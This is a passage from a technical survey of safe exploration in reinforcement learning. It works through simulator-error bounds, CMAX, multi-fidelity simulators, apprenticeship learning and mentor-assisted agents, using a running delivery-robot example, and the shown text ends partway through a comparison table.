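After n short trips and w wrecks, the robot therefore values "short" at (n − w + h)/(n + h). Suppose h = 8 and the robot already knows that "long" is worth 0.905. If the first short trip ends in a wreck, the value of "short" falls to 8/9, or 0.889, and the robot switches to "long". With the true x of 0.12, the robot makes about 44 short trips on average before it gives up on "short", with about five wrecks instead of 89. In nearly half of cases, it gives up within 12 trips.

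If x were really 0.05, "short" would be the better route, but the robot would still abandon it for good about one time in four and then lose 0.045 on every later job. A larger h makes this mistake less likely, but it also means losing more robots when the route is bad.

The effect of the imagined observations shrinks as h/n, while the statistical error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. With h = 8, the imagined observations have a weight of about 7 per cent after 100 trials and less than 0.1 per cent after 10,000. The agent therefore stops exploring deliberately long before its estimates are precise, but keeps improving them with data from its normal work. Kawaguchi proves that the period of deliberate exploration is at most proportional to h.

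He tested the method on a chain of five states in which the best policy moves to the far end but small rewards encourage the agent to stay at the start. Averaged over 1,000 runs, it earned more than four earlier algorithms. Two of these also worked reasonably well, but with settings for which their theoretical guarantees no longer held. In another test, where rare transitions had serious consequences, h = 8 gave the best result. These are small simulated problems, and a designer still has to decide how many failures to accept in exchange for a better policy.

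### When actions are missing from the description

All these methods assume that the designer has listed every available action. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies an agent that knows it may have overlooked some actions. A robot with more than 20 joints, for example, has far too many useful sequences of movements for its designers to program by hand.

Their model adds a special action, "explore", which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. D(1,t) is the probability that the t-th attempt in a state succeeds, given that one action remains undiscovered and all earlier attempts failed. Whether an agent can learn to act near-optimally depends on the sum

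D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + …

If the sum is infinite, URMAX, a modified R-max, can learn to act near-optimally. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this when a missing action could be better than the known ones.

Suppose the t-th attempt succeeds with probability 1/(t+1)². The chance that t attempts all fail is then

(1 − 1/2²) · (1 − 1/3²) · … · (1 − 1/(t+1)²) = (t+2)/(2(t+1))

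This is always above one half, so the agent has less than an even chance of ever finding the action. Knowing that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it gives doesn't help.

When the sum is infinite, its growth determines how long the search takes. URMAX stops searching in a state once the sum reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states. For five states and δ = 0.05, this is 5.99:

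| Chance of success at attempt t | Attempts needed in each state |
|---|---|
| 0.05 every time | 120 |
| 1/(t+1) | about 610 |
| 1/((t+1)·ln(t+1)) | about 10^78 |
| 1/(t+1)² | no number is enough |

The first row describes a random search through a finite set of actions. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter with a finite set of control settings, which takes polynomial time. A search for a mathematical proof is more like the lower rows, because each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed.

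URMAX doesn't need the number of states, the number of actions or the largest reward as inputs, because it starts with low guesses and raises them as it runs. It does need D, which Halpern and colleagues treat as the decision maker's own estimate. Data can't easily correct that estimate, because a long run of failures may mean either that the search is hard or that nothing is left to find. The model also treats the search itself as harmless, but after finding a new action the agent must try it many times to learn what it does. If the estimated search time is exponential, Halpern and colleagues advise the robot's designers to have engineers develop the missing actions themselves.

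## Using an inaccurate simulator

Learning by trial and error can take an enormous number of attempts. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019), in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*, write that the Go program AlphaGo and a robotic arm trained by OpenAI both took nearly a thousand years of human-equivalent experience. A simulator can supply this much experience through computation alone. An exact simulator would make real trials unnecessary, but most simulators are inaccurate in some way, such as in the friction of a floor or the weight of a load. A policy that does well in the simulator may therefore do badly in the real system.

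Suppose the depot's owner has a simulator that models the door correctly (y = 0.5) but has x = 0.05 instead of the true 0.12. In the simulator, "short" is worth 0.95 and "long" 0.905, so any planning method picks "short". In reality "short" is worth 0.88, and the owner loses 0.025 per job compared with "long". An error of the same size in the other direction, x = 0.19, would do no harm, because planning would then pick "long".

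### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh used to analyse E3, uses the error in probabilities to bound the error in value. It measures the error in probabilities by total-variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If a simulator gives a wreck probability of 0.05 instead of 0.12, the total-variation distance is 0.07.

Take a fixed policy, and let V be its value in the real system and V̂ its value in the simulator. Suppose that the rewards are correct, that no value exceeds V_max, and that the simulator's transition probabilities P̂ are within e of the true ones, P, for every state and action. The difference in value at a state s is then

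V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · Σ (P(s′) − P̂(s′)) · V(s′) + γ · Σ P̂(s′) · (V(s′) − V̂(s′))

The first sum is the effect of one wrong step. Moving a probability of e from some next states to others changes an average of values between 0 and V_max by at most e·V_max. The second sum is the error carried over from later steps. If d is the largest difference in value at any state, this sum is at most d. Therefore d ≤ γ·e·V_max + γ·d, which gives

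d ≤ γ·e·V_max/(1−γ)

For γ = 0.95, e = 0.01 and V_max = 1, the bound is 0.19. An error of one percentage point can therefore matter a great deal if it recurs at every step. For example, a machine might earn 0.05 per step for as long as it runs. Its value is 1 in a simulator where it never breaks, but its true value is 0.84 if it breaks with probability 0.01 per step.

The policy that performs best in the simulator can be up to 0.38 worse in reality than the best policy, because the simulator may undervalue the best policy by up to 0.19 and overvalue the chosen one by up to 0.19.

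The proof by Feng and colleagues also covers errors in the rewards, and it allows a reward of up to 1 at every step. They don't halve the sum of differences, so a total-variation error of 0.01 counts as β = 0.02. Their bound, β/(1−γ)², is then 8, or 40 per cent of the maximum value of 20. This is about twice as loose as the 19 per cent above.

Both versions assume that the error could occur at every step. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, proved a finer version for runs of fixed length, which multiplies the error at each state-action pair by the number of times the policy is expected to visit it. The robot takes the short route once per job, so an error of 0.07 in x changes the value by 0.07. The uniform bound loses its factor γ here because the reward arrives on entering G, so it gives 0.07/0.05 = 1.4, although no value at the depot exceeds 1. An owner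 should therefore check a simulator most carefully at the state-action pairs that the chosen policy visits most often.

### Ruling out actions before the first trial

A simulator can save trials even when it is too inaccurate to pick the best action. Feng and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Compute the optimal action values in the simulator.
2. In each state, discard every action whose value is more than about 2β/(1−γ)² below the best.
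3. Learn by real trials, using only the remaining actions.

The method is safe because no optimal action value in the simulator is wrong by more than β/(1−γ)². An action that trails the best action in the simulator by more than twice that amount can't be the best in reality. The number of samples needed is on the order of N/((1−γ)³ε²), where N is the total number of remaining actions in states that have more than one. If a system has ten actions per state and the simulator rules out eight everywhere, learning takes about a fifth as many samples as it would without the simulator. If only one action remains in each state, the owner needs no trials.

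With γ = 0.95 and β = 0.02, however, the threshold is 16 on a scale of 20, so the rule removes only terrible actions. Once β reaches about 0.025, it removes practically nothing. An owner who knows which numbers are doubtful can do better by planning with ranges that cover the possible errors. At the depot, suppose the simulator's x may be off by 0.07 either way and its y is exact. "Short" is then worth between 0.88 and 1, so both main routes remain, but the detour that reaches the corridor one step later is removed because it is worth only 0.86.

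Feng and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form. In their hard problem, each action leads to its own machine, which gives a reward of 1 per step until it stops. If the simulator gives all the machines the same chance of stopping, it provides no reason to prefer any of them, though in reality one may be slightly better than the rest. Finding the better machine requires as much experience, up to a constant factor, as learning without the simulator.

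They illustrated this with a simulated sailing problem, using a rough model within β = 0.3 of the true one. An agent that started with the rough model's action values did better at first than one that started without them, but both needed the same number of samples to reach the higher rewards. A rough simulator may therefore be enough for someone who wants a decent policy soon, but of little use to someone who needs a very small ε.

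These results assume a generative model of the real system, which is seldom available for a robot in the field.

### A single mistake in an unknown place

Jiang proved that a simulator can be useless even if it is wrong about only one action in one state. In his hard problem, an agent chooses among A actions, each leading to a different state. All these states give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, except one, where the probability is 0.5 + ε. The simulator gives 0.5 for all of them, so it is wrong about a single state-action pair, but the agent cannot tell from it which one. The agent still needs on the order of A/ε² trials. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.05, that is 400,000, up to a constant factor.

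In a more visual example from Jiang, a wall with one hidden gate separates an agent from a reward, and a run ends if the agent hits the wall. A simulator that shows a solid wall is wrong only at the gate, but the agent still has to test the wall piece by piece. The error is pessimistic because the simulator predicts that no policy can reach the reward.

Requiring the simulator to predict a high value at the start doesn't solve the problem. A simulator could show a gate in the wrong place. The agent would try to go through it, hit the wall and correct the simulator, which would then show a solid wall again. Anyone could produce such a simulator by guessing where the gate is.

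Jiang therefore requires the simulator to be "always optimistic". After correcting any subset of the state-action pairs it gets wrong, the best value in the resulting model must still be at least as high as in reality. A simulator that shows the true gate and adds a false one meets this condition, because correcting the false gate leaves the true one open.

At the depot, a simulator with x = 0.05 is always optimistic when the true x is 0.12. The correction lowers its best value from 0.95 to 0.905, the real optimum. If the simulator instead has x = 0.12 and the true x is 0.05, its best value is 0.905, below the real optimum of 0.95. The robot then always takes the long route, so its experience can't correct the error.

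### Repairing or penalising the wrong pairs

If the owner can edit the simulator, Jiang's first algorithm repairs it where real experience contradicts it:

1. Compute the best policy in the current model.
2. Run this policy in the real system several times and average the total reward.
3. If the average is no more than 0.7ε below the model's prediction, return the policy.
4. Otherwise keep running the policy and record what follows each action, until some state-action pair has enough records.
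5. Replace the model's probabilities for that pair with the observed frequencies and return to step 1.

The simulation lemma explains why the algorithm makes progress. If a policy's result differs greatly from the model's prediction, the policy makes an average of at least ε/10 visits per run to state-action pairs where the model is wrong. Records of these pairs therefore accumulate, and the algorithm has only a limited number of pairs to repair.

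Many simulators are too complicated to edit, so Jiang's other algorithm leaves the simulator unchanged. It ends a simulated run, with no further reward, whenever the agent takes an action that the simulator is known to model incorrectly. The planner then avoids that action unless the immediate reward justifies it.

Let k be the number of wrong pairs and H the length of a run, and scale the rewards so that a run earns at most 1 in total. Apart from logarithmic factors, the numbers of real runs are

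k·(k + ln(1/δ))·H⁴/ε³ for repairing

k·(k + ln(1/δ))·H²/ε³ for penalising

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, but with one wrong pair, H = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, they come to about 320 million runs for repairing and 3.2 million for penalising. The bound for penalising is lower because a penalised model depends only on which pairs are marked, whereas a repaired model also contains random estimates, which complicate the proof.

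Penalising can also give a worse policy than repairing. Suppose the depot's simulator has the right x but gives y = 0.8 instead of 0.5. Once the owner marks "push" as wrong, the long route looks worthless and the robot takes "short", with a value of 0.88. Repairing y would have kept the robot on the long route, with a value of 0.905. When the simulator isn't always optimistic, both algorithms guarantee only the lowest optimal value among the partly corrected models, less ε. The guarantee for penalising is never higher than the one for repairing and can fall to zero.

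The comparison in step 3 is useful even without the rest of the algorithm. For the simulator with x = 0.05, an ordinary test needs roughly 160 short trips to distinguish a 5 per cent wreck rate from 12 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. About 20 of those trips would end in wrecks. Learning x from nothing would take 89 wrecks, so the simulator helps, but when a simulator is wrong about a hazard, the owner still has to encounter that hazard to find out.

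Jiang proves that if someone collects all the real data without consulting the simulator, no algorithm can keep the number of runs polynomial in k, H and 1/ε, even when the simulator is always optimistic. The simulator is mainly useful for choosing which actions to try, so its owner should plan with it before collecting data.

Jiang acknowledges that it may be unrealistic to assume a simulator is wrong for only a few state-action pairs, since one with the wrong friction is slightly wrong everywhere. He therefore counts a pair as wrong only if its error noticeably changes the relevant values, which excludes many harmless differences.

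### Correcting a model along a real run

When a simulator is slightly wrong everywhere, one can correct it only where the system actually goes. Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006), in *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for systems such as vehicles, whose motion is continuous and nearly deterministic:

1. Find a good policy in the rough model.
2. Run it in the real system and record the states.
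3. For each moment of the run, add to the model's prediction the difference between the state that really followed and the one the model predicted. The corrected model now reproduces the run exactly.
4. Use the corrected model to work out which small change to the policy would increase the reward.
5. Test changes of different sizes in that direction on the real system, keep the best and return to step 2.

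The real run measures how good the policy is, and the model only has to give the direction in which to change it. A model can mispredict where a car ends up but still correctly predict that turning the wheel further left moves the car to the left.

An example with one control variable shows why this can be quick. A robot has to slide a parcel 10 metres. Its model predicts a distance of 2 metres per unit of force, but the true distance is 0.5 metres plus 1.6 metres per unit. The robot uses the model to choose a force of 5, and the parcel travels 8.5 metres. The robot then subtracts the missing 1.5 metres from all its predictions and chooses 5.75, which gives 9.7 metres. The next correction leads to a force of 5.9 and a distance of 9.94 metres. After three trials the error is 6 centimetres, although the model still has the wrong slope.

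Each correction leaves a fifth of the previous error, because the true slope is 80 per cent of the model's. If the true slope were more than twice the model's, each full correction would overshoot and leave a larger error, so step 5 tests several sizes. If the model's slope had the wrong sign, every change would go in the wrong direction. Abbeel and colleagues report near-optimal performance in the real system from a crude model and a few real trials. The method improves a policy locally, so it won't discover a completely different route.

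### Moving between simulators

Engineers often have several simulators, for instance a fast one that ignores wheel slip and a slower one that includes it. Cutler, Walsh and How (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, arrange them in a chain from the cheapest to the real system. Their algorithm, MFRL, decides at which level the agent should learn next:

1. Start in the cheapest simulator and explore as in R-max, with a learner that recognises which of its predictions are reliable.
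2. Once the agent has met only well-known states for long enough, move up one level.
3. At the new level, limit the value of each unknown action to its value one level below plus an allowance β.
4. Whenever the agent learns what an action does, copy the result to all lower levels.
5. If the agent has learned something new and now wants to take an action that it doesn't know one level below, go back down and plan again there.

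The allowance β is the maximum amount by which a simulator may undervalue an action compared with the next level. Suppose a depot simulator uses x = 0.20 when the true value is 0.05. The simulated value of "short" is then 0.80 instead of 0.95, so the robot would never try that route on the real site with β = 0, but would with β = 0.15. A larger allowance protects against pessimistic errors but leaves more actions to test.

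A small example from Cutler and colleagues has five actions, each of which takes 20 tries to measure:

| Level | Average rewards of the five actions | Tries with MFRL |
|---|---|---|
| crude simulator | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 100 |
| better simulator | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 80 |
| real system | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 40 |

The crude simulator rules out the fifth action and the better one rules out the third and fourth, so the agent needs to try only the first two in the real environment. Without simulators, it would need 100 real tries. If the first two actions each have a real reward of 0.4, MFRL needs 60 real tries, while a method that only moves up the chain of simulators needs 80.

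The researchers also tested MFRL on a 1/16-scale remote-controlled car that had to minimise its lap time. One simulator assumed that the car followed its commands perfectly, and the other modelled basic dynamics, including wheel slip. In one experiment, the car chose one of 125 combinations of turning radius, speed for curves and speed for straights before each three-lap run. Trying each combination twice on the real car would have taken 250 trials. Both MFRL and the method that only moves up found an optimal policy within 60 trials, and MFRL needed fewer than half as many trials as the other method.

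In a second experiment, the car chose a radius and a speed for each of the four segments of a lap. MFRL needed 35 per cent fewer real samples than the one-way method, and both reached lap times of just under 3.7 seconds. The perfect simulator had ruled out policies that were too slow, and the one with wheel slip had ruled out those that took curves too fast. Each result is an average of only three learning runs. The car returned to a fixed starting condition after leaving the track, so mistakes did little harm.

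Step 5 matters when a simulator contains a shortcut that doesn't exist at the level above. In one simulated world, the middle simulator had a gap in a puddle that was missing at the top level. The one-way method had to explore almost the whole puddle at the top level and took nearly as long as learning without simulators. MFRL returned to the middle simulator with what it had learned about the missing gap, found a way around the puddle there, and needed fewer than half as many samples at the top level.

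### Planning around wrong transitions

Sometimes a robot has to finish a task at its first attempt, with a simulator that nobody can correct in time. Vemula, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees*, developed an algorithm called CMAX for this case. It assumes that every action has a fixed outcome and that each step costs at most 1:

1. Plan a cheap path to the goal in the simulator and take its first action.
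2. Compare the state that follows with the simulator's prediction.
3. If they differ, raise the cost of that action in that state to the number of states, the most that any path without repeated states could cost.
4. Repeat from the new state until the robot reaches the goal.

Like Jiang's penalising algorithm, CMAX doesn't learn what the wrong actions do, but it needs no restarts. With S states and k wrong pairs, it reaches the goal in at most S·(k+1) steps if the planner can search the whole state space before each action. Between discoveries of wrong pairs, the robot follows a path that never repeats a state and so takes fewer than S steps, and it can make at most k discoveries. For 1,000 states and five wrong pairs, the limit is 6,000 steps. With less planning time per step, the limit is S², or a million steps in this example. Both limits require that there is always a path to the goal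 that avoids every pair already found to be wrong.

In large state spaces, CMAX also penalises the same action in nearby states. A wide neighbourhood may block good paths, while a narrow one forces the robot to discover more errors one at a time.

Vemula and colleagues tested CMAX on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. In one task, a heavy dumbbell was modeled as light, so the planned path lifted it over an obstacle. The arm reached its torque limit, and the robot then found a path behind the obstacle. It completed the task in 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light object. In another task, a shoulder joint had failed, but the model didn't include this. The robot reached the goal with its other joints in 13 steps, compared with 10 when the joint worked. Each count comes from a single run on the real robot, without practice.

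They also compared methods in simulation. In a pushing task with obstacles missing from the model, CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, a planner with an accurate model in 17, and two methods that learned corrections to the model in three and ten. On a grid where the model omitted ice that made the robot slide, the average numbers of steps to the goal were:

| Icy cells | CMAX | Planner that updates its model | Q-learning without planning |
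|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 78 | 3,914 |
| 40% | 231 | 219 | 1,220 |
| 80% | 2,869 | 2,185 | 996 |

When the model was wrong in most places, ignoring it worked best. Correcting it worked slightly better than CMAX on this grid, where the whole model fit in a table and updates were easy.

CMAX isn't suitable for the depot. It assumes that the robot can reach the goal from every state, so it offers no protection from a wreck. It also treats chance failures as errors in the simulator. Suppose that every push opens the door in the simulator, and that the robot can go back from C to D. In reality a push fails half the time, and one failure raises the cost of pushing to 5. Going back and taking "short" costs only 2, so the robot takes the dangerous route even though another push could open the door.

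Repeated tasks are also difficult for CMAX, because once it has penalised an action, it uses that action again only if all the alternatives are worse. *CMAX++* (2020) keeps an estimate of the real cost of reaching the goal through each action that the simulator predicts wrongly. After each such action, it updates the estimate to the cost of the step plus the estimated cost from the state actually reached. The planner uses these estimates for the wrongly predicted actions and the simulator for the others. Good estimates may take many attempts, so an adaptive version follows the CMAX plan as long as its cost isn't much higher than that of the CMAX++ plan.

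Vemula, in *Inaccurate Models and How to Use Them*, compares the methods on 20 repetitions of a task in which a seven-joint arm moves a heavy object that the model treats as light. The table gives the average steps in successful attempts and the success rate:

| Method | 1st repetition | 5th repetition | 20th repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMAX | 17.8 (100%) | 13.6 (60%) | 15.0 (20%) |
| CMAX++ | 17.0 (100%) | 14.2 (100%) | 10.8 (100%) |
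| Adaptive CMAX++ | 17.8 (100%) | 11.6 (100%) | 10.6 (100%) |
| Q-learning | 172.4 (100%) | 23.2 (80%) | 10.2 (80%) |

CMAX deteriorates because the growing list of penalised actions eventually blocks every reasonable path. CMAX++ avoids this, but its guarantee requires an admissible simulator, meaning one that never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal.

### Randomised simulators

A designer who doesn't know the right settings can also vary them. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new random values for quantities such as friction, mass or delay on each run, and the designer looks for a policy that does well on average. Rickard and colleagues also sample models, but they look for the policy with the best worst case.

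Suppose the depot's door is equally likely to be stiff (y = 0.2) or loose (y = 0.8), and x is known to be 0.12. The short route is worth 0.88 in either case. In a simulator set to the average, y = 0.5, the long route is worth 0.905, so a planner would choose it. But the long route's true value is 0.792 with a stiff door and 0.938 with a loose one, an average of 0.865. A randomised simulator accounts for both cases, so a planner using it would choose the short route.

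A policy with memory can do better still, because it can learn in the simulator how to explore. Suppose each simulated run consists of ten jobs with the same door. The robot can then learn to take the long route on the first job, keep using it if the first push opens the door, and otherwise switch to "short". The first job is worth 0.865 on average and each later one 0.894, so the ten jobs total 8.92, compared with 8.80 for always taking "short". On the real site, the robot needs only one exploratory trip, which can't wreck it. In larger problems, designers usually train a neural network with memory to find such a policy.

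The designer now has to choose what to vary and how widely, instead of choosing a single setting. If the simulator draws x from anywhere between 0 and 0.5, "short" is worth only 0.75 on average, so the robot always avoids it, even if the true x is 0.05. If the designer leaves something out of the simulator, the robot may misinterpret what it observes. Suppose the real door always sticks on the first push and then opens with probability 0.8. The long route is worth 0.891, still more than "short", but the robot takes the failed push as evidence of a stiff door and gives up on the door. An owner with ten such depots could notice the mistake, because the first push would fail at all ten. In the simulator, that would happen only about once in 1,000 times.

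## Relying on demonstrations and on a helper

Sometimes nobody can write down a model or build a simulator, but someone can do the task. A pilot can fly a helicopter without knowing its equations of motion, and an operator may drive the depot's robot to G every day without having estimated x or y. Such a person can demonstrate the task before learning starts or be available to help while the robot learns.

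### Learning from a teacher's runs

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that starts from demonstrations and never explores deliberately. It assumes that the owner knows the states, actions and rewards, that every run restarts after H steps, and that only the transition probabilities are missing:

1. The teacher does the task many times. The owner records all states and actions and averages the total reward.
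2. Fit a transition model to all the records so far.
3. Compute a nearly optimal policy for this model.
4. Run the policy several times in the real system and average its total reward.
5. If this average is no more than α/2 below the teacher's, keep the policy and stop. Otherwise, add the new records to the old ones and return to step 2.

This algorithm runs only policies that look best for the task, whereas E3 sometimes heads for unknown states on purpose. Abbeel and Ng expect a client who pays for experiments to accept their approach more easily. They also note that engineers do something similar by hand. When a controller works in the simulator but fails on the machine, the engineers adjust the simulator until it predicts the failure.

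The number of failures is limited because each one reveals an error in the model. Suppose there are enough demonstrations for the model to predict the teacher's average reward to within α/8. The planner could have picked the teacher's policy, so the policy it did pick has a predicted reward at most α/8 below the teacher's predicted reward. That prediction is therefore at most α/4 below the teacher's actual reward. A policy that fails the test in step 5 actually earns at least 3α/8 less than the teacher, even if both measured averages are off by α/16. The model therefore overestimates that policy's reward by at least α/8.

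As in Jiang's method of repairing a simulator, the policy must then visit state-action pairs where the model is wrong. Here, the probability of doing so is at least α/(16·H·R_max) per run, where R_max is the largest reward. The new records gradually correct the model at those pairs, so the failures eventually end.

The argument also requires the model to stay accurate about the teacher's policy as records from other policies are added. This is easy when the model is a table of states, because more records of a state-action pair only improve that pair's estimate. In a continuous system, such as a helicopter, all the records influence the same few coefficients, so later data could make an earlier fit less accurate. Abbeel and Ng consider systems whose next state is a linear function of the control input and of known features of the current state, plus noise. They prove that, with enough demonstrations,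 the model still predicts the teacher's runs accurately even if an adversary chooses the later data.

With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm is guaranteed to stop after a polynomial number of failures with a policy whose expected reward is at most α below the teacher's. The guarantee doesn't limit how far this policy can fall below the best possible one, and all the failures happen in the real system. The constants are as impractical as those for E3. For the depot's five states and two actions, with ten-step runs and α = δ = 0.05, the proof requires more than 10^16 demonstrations and allows about 8 × 10^15 failed policies.

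The teacher doesn't always have to perform well. The proof only requires the first model to be accurate for one good policy, so a few good runs among many bad ones can be enough, and so can bad runs that pass through the right states.

### A teacher who always takes the long route

Suppose the depot's teacher always takes "long". With y = 0.5, each demonstration contains two pushes at the door on average, so about 30 demonstrations supply the 61 pushes needed to estimate the value of "long" to within 0.05, but they contain no data on x.

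The algorithm's next step depends on how the owner fills this gap. If the model gives an untried action an equal chance of every listed outcome, "short" is worth 0.5. The robot then copies the teacher, passes the test on the first attempt and never wrecks. If x is really 0.05, the robot misses a route worth 0.95, but the guarantee still holds because the teacher missed it too.

If untried actions instead succeed by default in the model, "short" is worth 1 there and the robot tries it. With α = 0.02 and 100 test jobs, the robot wrecks about 12 times, since the true x is 0.12. The average of 0.88 is below the pass mark of 0.895, so the owner adds the records, and the next policy takes the long route. But about one time in three, the robot happens to wreck ten or fewer times, and the owner wrongly adopts "short". A method without deliberate exploration can therefore still send robots into a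 hazard if its model has no data there and treats untried actions as successful.

The teacher's choice of route may be evidence about x. If the teacher knows both routes well and picks the one with the higher value, x must be at least 0.095. If the teacher also counts a wreck as a loss of 1, x need only be at least 0.048. If the teacher takes the long route out of habit, the choice isn't evidence about x. The algorithm doesn't use this kind of evidence, so the owner has to ask the teacher the reason for the choice and put the answer into the model as a range for x.

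### Helicopters

Abbeel and Ng developed their method with helicopters in mind. Their first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges to see how the helicopter responded. The strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air. Abbeel and Ng report that none of the many dozens of policies they had computed from their models ever jerked the helicopter about in this way.

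In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) had a pilot fly first and used the flights to find a model of the dynamics and a reward function. A real radio-controlled helicopter then performed a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of funnel, which no autonomous helicopter had done before. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) combined this with their other work on learning from demonstrations. Their helicopter also learned "chaos", which many consider the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, from an expert who demonstrated only flips on the spot.

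These flights show that demonstrations can replace exploration on a fast and fragile machine. They are weaker evidence for Abbeel and Ng's loop, because the later systems combined several techniques. A helicopter's dynamics also vary smoothly, so a pilot's flights provide information about similar manoeuvres the pilot never flew. In the depot, by contrast, the teacher could push at the door for a year and learn nothing about the short route.

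### An advisor who never enters a trap

A helper on call can answer questions that the demonstrations left open. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent can hand over any single action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must take an optimal action with at least some small probability p. An agent that always delegated could still do badly, because if no action is dangerous, even an advisor who acts at random meets both conditions.

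The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both the system and the advisor's habits. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the current beliefs, and follow its best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it is safe, and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates.
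3. Update the beliefs from what the advisor did and what followed, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

Suppose the depot's robot returns to D after each delivery, so a wreck ends a long series of rewards. Under hypothesis A, "short" never wrecks the robot, and the advisor takes each route half the time. Under hypothesis B, "short" can wreck the robot, and the advisor never takes it. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 per cent.

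Whenever the robot draws A, it would take "short", but the advisor would never do so under B, so the robot delegates. If the advisor takes "short", the robot rules out B at once. If the advisor takes "long", the robot's belief in A falls to 33 per cent, and after five such answers it is down to 3 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the robot then discards A and always takes the long route. If B is true, the robot reaches this point without ever taking the short route. If A is true, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the advisor answers "long" five times in a row, which makes the robot slower than it could be but does not wreck it.

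### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of systems with finitely many states. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of models, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history. They assume that the true system and the mentor's policy are both on the agent's lists, and that the true reward is always above some positive number.

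Their agent assigns a probability to every model. It selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. It also estimates the value the mentor would achieve, using a model and a mentor policy drawn at random from its beliefs. If this estimate exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own policy by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor takes the next action.

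Such an agent probably never causes an event for the first time. For any event that has not yet happened, the list of models includes one that matches the true system except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. Until then, this model fits the data as well as the true one, so the data cannot rule it out. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model among its worst cases, and an action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or calls the mentor.

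The probability that the agent ever causes the event is at most (1−β)/w, where w is the twin's initial probability. If w = 0.001, keeping this bound to 5 per cent requires β = 0.99995. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, but a computer must be able to recognise it from the history and the action just chosen, within limits on time and memory. At the depot, "a robot sets off by the short route" is such an event, but "a robot is wrecked" is not, because it depends on chance after the robot has acted. If the mentor never takes "short", a sufficiently pessimistic robot probably never will either, even if x is tiny.

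The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, and the agent learns to favour the better action. But Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long any of this takes, and the computation is intractable for all but very simple lists of models.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use a measure of similarity instead of beliefs about models. They define the payoff of each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving all T steps. The agent never sees these chances and learns only from a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

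The main assumption is "local generalisation". If the agent in situation s takes the mentor's action for situation s′, the chance of a catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's action for s by at most L times the distance between s and s′.

For example, suppose the depot's state includes a rain reading between 0 and 1, and the mentor takes "short" whenever the reading is below 0.3. One day the reading is 0.33, and the robot's best guess is that the mentor would take "short". On the nearest day when the mentor took "short", the reading was 0.29, a distance of 0.04. If the robot asks only when this distance exceeds 0.05, it mistakenly takes "short" without asking, but with L = 0.5 the mistake adds at most 0.02 to the risk. At a reading of 0.6, the robot would have asked.

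Asking in unfamiliar situations thus limits the harm from each mistake. To limit the number of mistakes, the agent keeps a weight for every candidate rule and reduces the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random in familiar situations to keep the weights up to date.

Local generalisation isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their construction divides the range of situations into sections and picks the safe action in each one independently. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong step has an average risk of only 0.000025, but about 450,000 such steps leave the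 agent a survival chance of roughly 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

They therefore also assume that the mentor's rule comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary, harmless settings. Rules of the form "short below some rain limit" are such a class, provided the readings don't concentrate too heavily on a few values.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended the result to reward in MDPs with traps. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and acts independently, so an agent that falls into a trap on the first step loses reward on every later step. If the agent's actions raise the chance of a wrong transition by r in total, then at any given step the agent has a probability of at most about r of being in a worse state than the mentor would be. Over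 T steps, the agent therefore loses at most about T·r in reward, and r shrinks as T grows.

### What each guarantee promises

In the table, n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation, and constants and logarithms are left out.

| | What the helper must do | Calls to the helper | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | never enter a trap; act optimally with probability above p | (1−γ)^(−1/4) | within (1−γ)^(1/4) of the optimum, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
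| Cohen and Hutter | follow some policy on the agent's list | the chance of a call goes to 0, at no known speed | eventually at least the mentor's value; probably no unprecedented events |
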